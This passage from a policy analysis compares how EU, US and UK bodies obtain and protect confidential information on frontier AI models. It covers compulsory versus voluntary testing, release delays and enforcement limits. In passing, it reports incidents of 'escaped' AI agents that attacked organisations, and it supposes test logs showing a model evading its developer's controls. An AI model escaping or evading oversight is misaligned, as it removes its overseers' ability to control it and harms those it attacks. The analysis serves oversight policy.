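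This makes the amendment a poor substitute for the access that AISI lost in September. No water company depends on an unreleased model, so a power based on what essential services depend on does not suit testing before release. The government might argue that it needs to examine a supplier's next model before it replaces the current one. A developer could fairly answer that if Parliament had meant to create a licensing system for new models, it would have said so.

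It is also unclear how much AISI would benefit from the bill, which builds on 2018 regulations enforced by sector regulators, such as Ofcom for digital infrastructure. Those regulators might ask AISI for technical help, and its scientists might then handle documents that a company had been forced to provide. A developer would want to know whether AISI kept those documents separate from any the developer had shared voluntarily.

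Telecompaper reported that the government proposed sharing information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The limit would reassure a developer worried about China, but it would also exclude Japan, which has its own AI institute.

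A geographical limit does not do the job of a duty of secrecy. The 2018 regulations allow officials to share only what is relevant and proportionate, which leaves them considerable discretion. An express ban on disclosure would help developers by binding officials directly. Section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act would then also apply, which is an absolute exemption for information that another law forbids a public body to release.

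As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. Its effect on AI developers will depend largely on later regulations, which the government intends to write after consulting industry.

The bill was not yet law at the start of December. The Commons considered changes made by the House of Lords on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later, the Prime Minister's Office promised another amendment committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. Government offices that might eventually require developers to disclose confidential information could therefore remain exempt from the security rules that apply to water companies.

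### Whether the law should guarantee access

A Commons committee wants Parliament to deal directly with access to AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. The second is the "lack of statutory powers for model access". Several others also concern information the government cannot count on getting, including pre-release evidence of safety, independent checks on companies' claims and reports of incidents.

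The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get early access to models, or that a company will act when it assesses a risk differently from the government. Even if every developer shared everything, AISI could find a dangerous flaw and explain it to the company, and the company could still release the model.

The committee proposed combining specific new laws with a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could still attach conditions to selling a model in Britain, as the EU does for its own market. It is harder to predict whether companies would accept those conditions or delay releasing their models there.

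In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, arguing that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives this argument some support. It found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

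The figures do not show that a testing law would make much difference. Britain had no such law, so something else must explain its 7%. Even if the AI Act caused all of the remaining gap, that would be four releases in every hundred, and the Act imposes many duties besides giving regulators access.

Reynolds' position suggests that ministers do not intend to give AISI a general right to test models before release. It does not strictly contradict the October amendment, which concerns suppliers to essential services rather than every advanced model.

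The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also preferred persuasion. On 29 November, AISI's directors briefed him on the growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and he had the letter published the next day. He responded by asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluations. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he also called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks.

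The speed of publication should matter to developers as much as the policy. AISI's advice to the prime minister may draw on tests of unreleased models, and a politician can decide within a day to publish it. A sensible nondisclosure agreement would let AISI brief ministers freely but require it to check with the developer before publishing anything that reveals the company's secrets.

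## Protection and access compared across the three regimes

A hypothetical American developer sells its models in Europe and has written a 40-page internal report on how far AI speeds up its own research. The first 25 pages describe how the company timed its engineers on research tasks with and without an unreleased model, and concluded that the model roughly doubles its research speed. The other 15 pages are test logs, which include pieces of training code. Governments would want the report because a company that is speeding up may reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Rivals and investors would also want it.

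### One report in three offices

The table assumes that the developer marked the report as confidential and, in the US and the UK, handed it over under a nondisclosure agreement.

| Question | AI Office | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | No, if the Commission needs the report to check compliance | Yes | Yes |
| Who may read it? | Commission staff, their experts and contractors, and national authorities | People the agreement names, and congressional committees that ask for it | People the agreement names, and Parliament if the Commons demands it |
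| Can a journalist obtain it? | Probably not, except for harmless passages | Probably not | Probably not |
| Can it go to another government? | Yes, to a foreign regulator with a confidentiality arrangement, but probably not to CAISSI or AISI | Only with the developer's consent, unless another law authorises it | In most cases, only with the developer's consent |
| Can officials use it against the developer? | Yes, as evidence for a fine | CAISSI cannot; another agency might, unless the agreement forbids it | AISI cannot; the duty of confidence limits other departments |
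| When must officials delete it? | When they no longer need it, which may take years | On the date in the agreement, if there is one | On the date in the agreement, if there is one |
| What follows a leak? | Discipline for the official responsible, and a difficult claim for damages | Possible prosecution of the official, and an uncertain claim for compensation | A civil claim, with prosecution only in special cases |

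The developer could still contest a European request by arguing that the report measures its engineers' productivity, or that the AI Act's research exclusion covers an unreleased model. The Commission could answer that providers must assess the risk of losing control of their models, and that a company working twice as fast needs to repeat that assessment more often, including for models already on sale. The Commission would probably get the first 25 pages, but it would have more trouble showing that it strictly needed the training code in the logs.

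Redaction would protect this report poorly because the secret is its conclusion, which is how much faster the developer was working. In the banking report from earlier sections, the author could black out the method and leave the conclusion visible. Here, a rival could use the figure to judge how urgently to copy the developer, and an investor could trade on it, without seeing the logs. The developer would have to ask officials to protect that number wherever it appeared, including in the officials' own notes and briefings.

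The answers about journalists would change if government testers repeated the experiment. If they found that the model made research 1.7 times as fast, the US and UK exemptions for companies' confidential information would be hard to apply to that figure. In the EU, the Commission could answer a public request for it without consulting the developer.

The regimes differ most in how officials can use the report. The AI Office reads it and also prepares cases for fines, so an admission that nobody had reassessed the model's risks could become evidence. CAISI and AISI cannot fine anyone. But if the American agreement did not limit use, the report might reach the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. That would put a developer at risk if it had told shareholders of a fivefold speed-up and the report contradicted the claim.

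In the American case, there may be no nondisclosure agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing" under updated memoranda, which may not include binding secrecy terms.

A careful developer would split the report, sending the 25 pages and letting officials read the logs on the developer's premises. CAISI and AISI would probably accept that, because they might otherwise get nothing. The Commission could accept it too, but its procedural regulation has companies send documents digitally, so the developer should expect a demand for a copy.

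### Whom each body can reach, and when

The AI Office can reach the most companies. Its first requests went to more than 30, while CAISI has five publicly known agreements and AISI has three public memoranda. Meta is not a party to any of those eight. Borak named Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents, so governments may well want to see Meta's internal reports, but only the AI Office has a known right to demand them.

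The Commission will struggle to show that the AI Act entitles it to test a model that its developer never offers in the EU. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still had no access to it. Developers tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so the Office may be least able to test the models it most needs to examine.

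CAISSI and AISI aim to test models before release. The preview scheme under Order 14409 should give the US government access earlier still, before a developer's trusted partners get the model. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had not disclosed when companies would begin using the framework. The government has since admitted to holding 28 messages that name trusted partners, which suggests that some companies have begun using it.

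Virkkunen said in July that the AI Act requires advanced models to be evaluated before they go on the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). But that duty falls on the provider and does not give the AI Office a right to test the model itself before launch. Because of the research exclusion, the Office's power to test a model probably begins only when the model reaches the market. Virkkunen also announced a call to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, which the Commission hopes to have in operation by 2027.

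A timetable built around release does not suit the 40-page report, which describes a model already in use inside the company, perhaps months before launch. The company might never sell that model. In the Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026), Trevor Fitzpatrick made a related criticism, that the AI Act assumes a system is well defined when a company deploys it and that its risks then stay stable. Voluntary agreements have an advantage here because the two sides can agree to study anything. The agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 cover tests before deployment and "targeted research", which could include a study of research speed.

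The law also gives the AI Office the deepest access, including to the weights and memory of a running model, but as far as outsiders know, it has not yet used this power. AISI has tested more than 30 models with developers' consent, and American testers can receive versions without safeguards. To check the developer's claim about its research, testers would need the model, the company's internal tools and some of its engineers' time. The Commission can probably order a company to provide the model and tools, but it is hard to see how it could compel the engineers to cooperate.

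Developers can end voluntary access at any time. Under the AI Act, a developer that refused access would risk a fine unless it left the EU market, so the Commission's access should last longer. But the developer's own government can interfere with either kind of access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the US directive of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to suspend access to two models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

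AI Office staff have to be EU citizens, so the directive would have shut out nearly all of them. If the Commission had already held its August powers and ordered a test, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the Commission or the US government. The US lifted the controls before that could happen. According to SC Media UK, access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a system for verifying users' nationality, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations. A later directive could create the same conflict, and neither the AI Act nor the procedural regulation has a rule for resolving it.

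### The argument over compulsion

Supporters of voluntary access say that compulsion makes companies disclose the minimum, through their lawyers. For example, a developer that receives a formal letter asking for documents on research speed might send 40 pages but leave out messages in which two engineers doubt the headline figure, unless the letter clearly covers them. An engineer who trusted the testers might have mentioned those doubts informally. Voluntary cooperation should also be quicker, because nobody has to draft a request or argue about its scope.

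Politicians and commentators who oppose compulsion seldom argue in those terms. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, and Smith, the critic of the cyber security bill, worried mainly that Britain would lose quick access to the foreign models it depends on. British caution about regulation also predates AISI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) traces the country's wait-and-see approach and preference for narrow rules to 2016–2019.

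People who favour regulation express the worry about lawyers more clearly. Gauci argued that the AI Act invites "defensive opacity", in which companies protect secrets by slowing the process down, whatever the legal merit of their claims. Christoph warned that the EU might end up with "paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without generating actionable safety information".

Christoph nonetheless wanted the Commission to use its powers early, citing the Digital Services Act as a precedent. Within months of that law's main duties taking effect, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined none of them in the first year. In Christoph's view, platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality still took them more seriously once the Commission began asking detailed questions.

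On this view, voluntary access fails when interests diverge, because a developer may hold back a report that could delay a launch even if it readily shares those that make it look careful. The Commons committee that listed Britain's lack of legal access to models as a gap in its AI safety rules shares this view, as do Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who criticise AISI's reliance on goodwill. Narayan, the AI minister, partly agreed in October, telling Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. Narayan was arguing for independent testing, but did not ask for a legal right to carry it out.

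### How the two sides fared in 2026

Constantin relayed that the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents about the escaped agents insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests. Supporters of compulsory disclosure would have expected this, since both companies had something to lose. But the Office was judging its own need for more power, and outsiders cannot compare the voluntary documents with the formal replies.

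The Office reportedly sent further questions in November, perhaps because the first formal replies were as thin as critics of cooperation would expect, or perhaps because it had thought of more to ask. Supporters of cooperation can also point out that both companies disclosed the incidents in July, before the Commission could compel them to say anything. This is fair, although the organisations that the agents attacked could have disclosed the incidents themselves.

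A comparison from before August, when the AI Office had no more power over developers than AISI did, seems more favourable to cooperation. The Office spent months asking for Anthropic's Mythos model, while British ministers were telling Parliament that AISI received recent models before release. A company may well hesitate to give its model to a body that will soon be able to fine it. But AISI also had a longer record of testing and could offer developers something in return, such as finding weaknesses for them to fix, so fear of fines may have had little to do with the difference.

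AISI reportedly lost access for 17 days in September after a White House request, with no known dispute between the institute and the developers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had already called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", according to The Next Web. McBride thinks Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

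Interests diverged as critics of voluntary access had predicted, but the divergence was between two governments. A British statute would have given AISI a stronger legal claim without changing the White House's position, and a developer might fear an American export order more than a British fine. Supporters of cooperation can reply that lobbying restored access within weeks. The restored access came too late for Mythos 5.1, because approved partners already had the model.

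Developers' cooperation with the government in the United States is not clearly voluntary. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described Order 14409 as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". SC Media UK reported that, in the same month as the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT 5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. A developer in that position may be frank with officials because it trusts them or because it wants to be able to sell its product.

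The events of 2026 are stronger evidence that voluntary access is fragile than that compulsion makes companies less frank. AISI's loss of access was public, but companies' replies to the Commission are secret, so outsiders cannot yet tell how frank the lawyers allowed them to be.

### Whether European rules delay new models

Reynolds and Smith both assume that stricter rules would bring new models to Britain later, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best data on this. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the US, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

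Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. The dataset contains 68 such cases. Since 11% and 7% of 375 releases are about 41 and 26, the researchers probably counted a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places.

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law caused most of the trouble, especially its rules on training models with personal data, and it affected images, audio and live video more than text. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing support for a language. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so GovAI attributed the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

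The percentages overstate the problem for most users. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though programmers there could use the model through an API as soon as Americans could. Meta raised the averages by delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The problem has generally shrunk over time.

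None of this shows whether developers hold models back because they fear for their secrets or dislike handing over documents. The data ends in May 2026, and the Commission could not demand documents until August. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything, and *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) notes both the finding and their caution about it. In the first five months of 2026, when the Act's paperwork was already compulsory, companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in the EU or the UK. That is mildly reassuring about the paperwork, but five months is a short time.

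A longer study of the same kind would still have problems. A company that kept a model out of Europe to protect its training methods would have no reason to announce it, so the motive would probably not appear in public sources. Another company might blame regulation for a launch that was late for other reasons. The EU and the UK also differ in too many ways to attribute the four-point gap to a single law. A model that a company uses only internally, like the one in the 40-page report, would never appear in a list of releases.

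Researchers could compare releases before and after August 2026, which would cover the right period, but they would have to allow for how the Commission chose the recipients of its first requests. It left out some providers with which it was already in close dialogue. If those providers then released their models on time, it might be because they received no formal request or because they were already on good terms with the regulator.

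John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, asked policymakers to consider delays when they design and apply rules for AI (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). His advice applies to a law on access to models as much as to any other law. But the 7% figure is weak evidence for Smith's case against the cyber security bill, because most of the recorded delays came from data protection law, which the bill's provisions on AI suppliers do not address. The study suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

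### Access without punishment

A government could try to get information reliably while keeping companies frank, for example by requiring them to hand it over but strictly limiting its use for enforcement. Aviation has worked roughly this way for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence after a crash, but it cannot fine the airline, and federal law keeps the board's own accident report out of lawsuits for damages. American pilots can also report safety problems to NASA, and the aviation regulator's rules generally stop it from using those reports to punish them. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

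Under a similar law for AI, the developer would have to give its 40-page report to a testing institute, and no regulator could use that copy to seek a fine. The regulator would still need to be able to prove the same facts from other evidence. Otherwise a company could protect any embarrassing document by giving it to the institute first. The law would also need an exception for reports the company had falsified.

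Leads are harder to deal with. If the institute tells the regulator which question to ask, the limit protects little. If the regulator has to prove that it thought of every question independently, each case may become a dispute about who knew what and when, as happens in American criminal trials of people who testified under a promise of immunity. Keeping the institute and the regulator in separate organisations, and recording everything that passes between them, would make such disputes easier to settle.

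A limit on fines should not stop officials from acting on a danger. If the test logs showed a model evading its developer's controls, the institute would need to be able to warn others, and someone would need the power to keep the model off the market. But a forced withdrawal could cost a large developer more than any fine. Its lawyers would still review the report carefully before it was sent, so a promise not to punish would make the developer more candid, but not completely so.

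The AI Act offers nothing quite like this. Even the new limit in Article 75a, which covers certain AI systems, allows the Commission to use what it collects for any purpose under the Act, including fines. The closest mechanism is in Article 93, which lets a provider offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compared this to how companies settle competition cases without a finding against them, and thought it could be powerful if the Commission used it early and openly. A developer might volunteer the 40-page report hoping for this outcome, but the Commission could refuse the commitments and keep the report. The Commission can also reopen a closed case under its procedural regulation if the provider breaks its commitments or if the information behind the decision was incomplete.

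Britain could introduce a limit on enforcement more easily, since AISI is already separate from the regulators that would fine companies under the cyber security bill. Narayan has spoken of finding ways to identify and report near misses. Companies are unlikely to report these candidly if each report could lead to a penalty, so near-miss reporting would be a good place to try the aviation model. The government could make the reports compulsory, send them to AISI, and bar the regulators from using them as evidence.

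The US proposals concern who should assess the models. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and rules on outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. The arrangement could also help developers, because the agencies might need to see only the centre's assessment while the test logs stayed in the laboratory. But participation would remain voluntary, and because the Defense Department would choose the assessors, they would be much less independent of the government than of the companies.

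The White House has considered leaving more to the industry. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. FINRA is such a body for American finance. Brokers must generally join it, and it can require them to produce records. An AI version could make disclosure a condition of membership without waiting for Congress. But its members would be close competitors, so developers would want its staff to have no ties to any of them. A company could also decline to join unless the government gave it a reason to.

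Gauci's 30-day limit on justifying secrecy claims would address delay, because the regulator would automatically receive any material whose secrecy the company had not justified by then. Officials would examine it in a secure facility, which a levy on the industry could fund. The facility would protect the developer's training code well, since few people could memorise it. It would offer less protection for the first 25 pages of the report, because an official could still remember after leaving that the company's research had doubled in speed.
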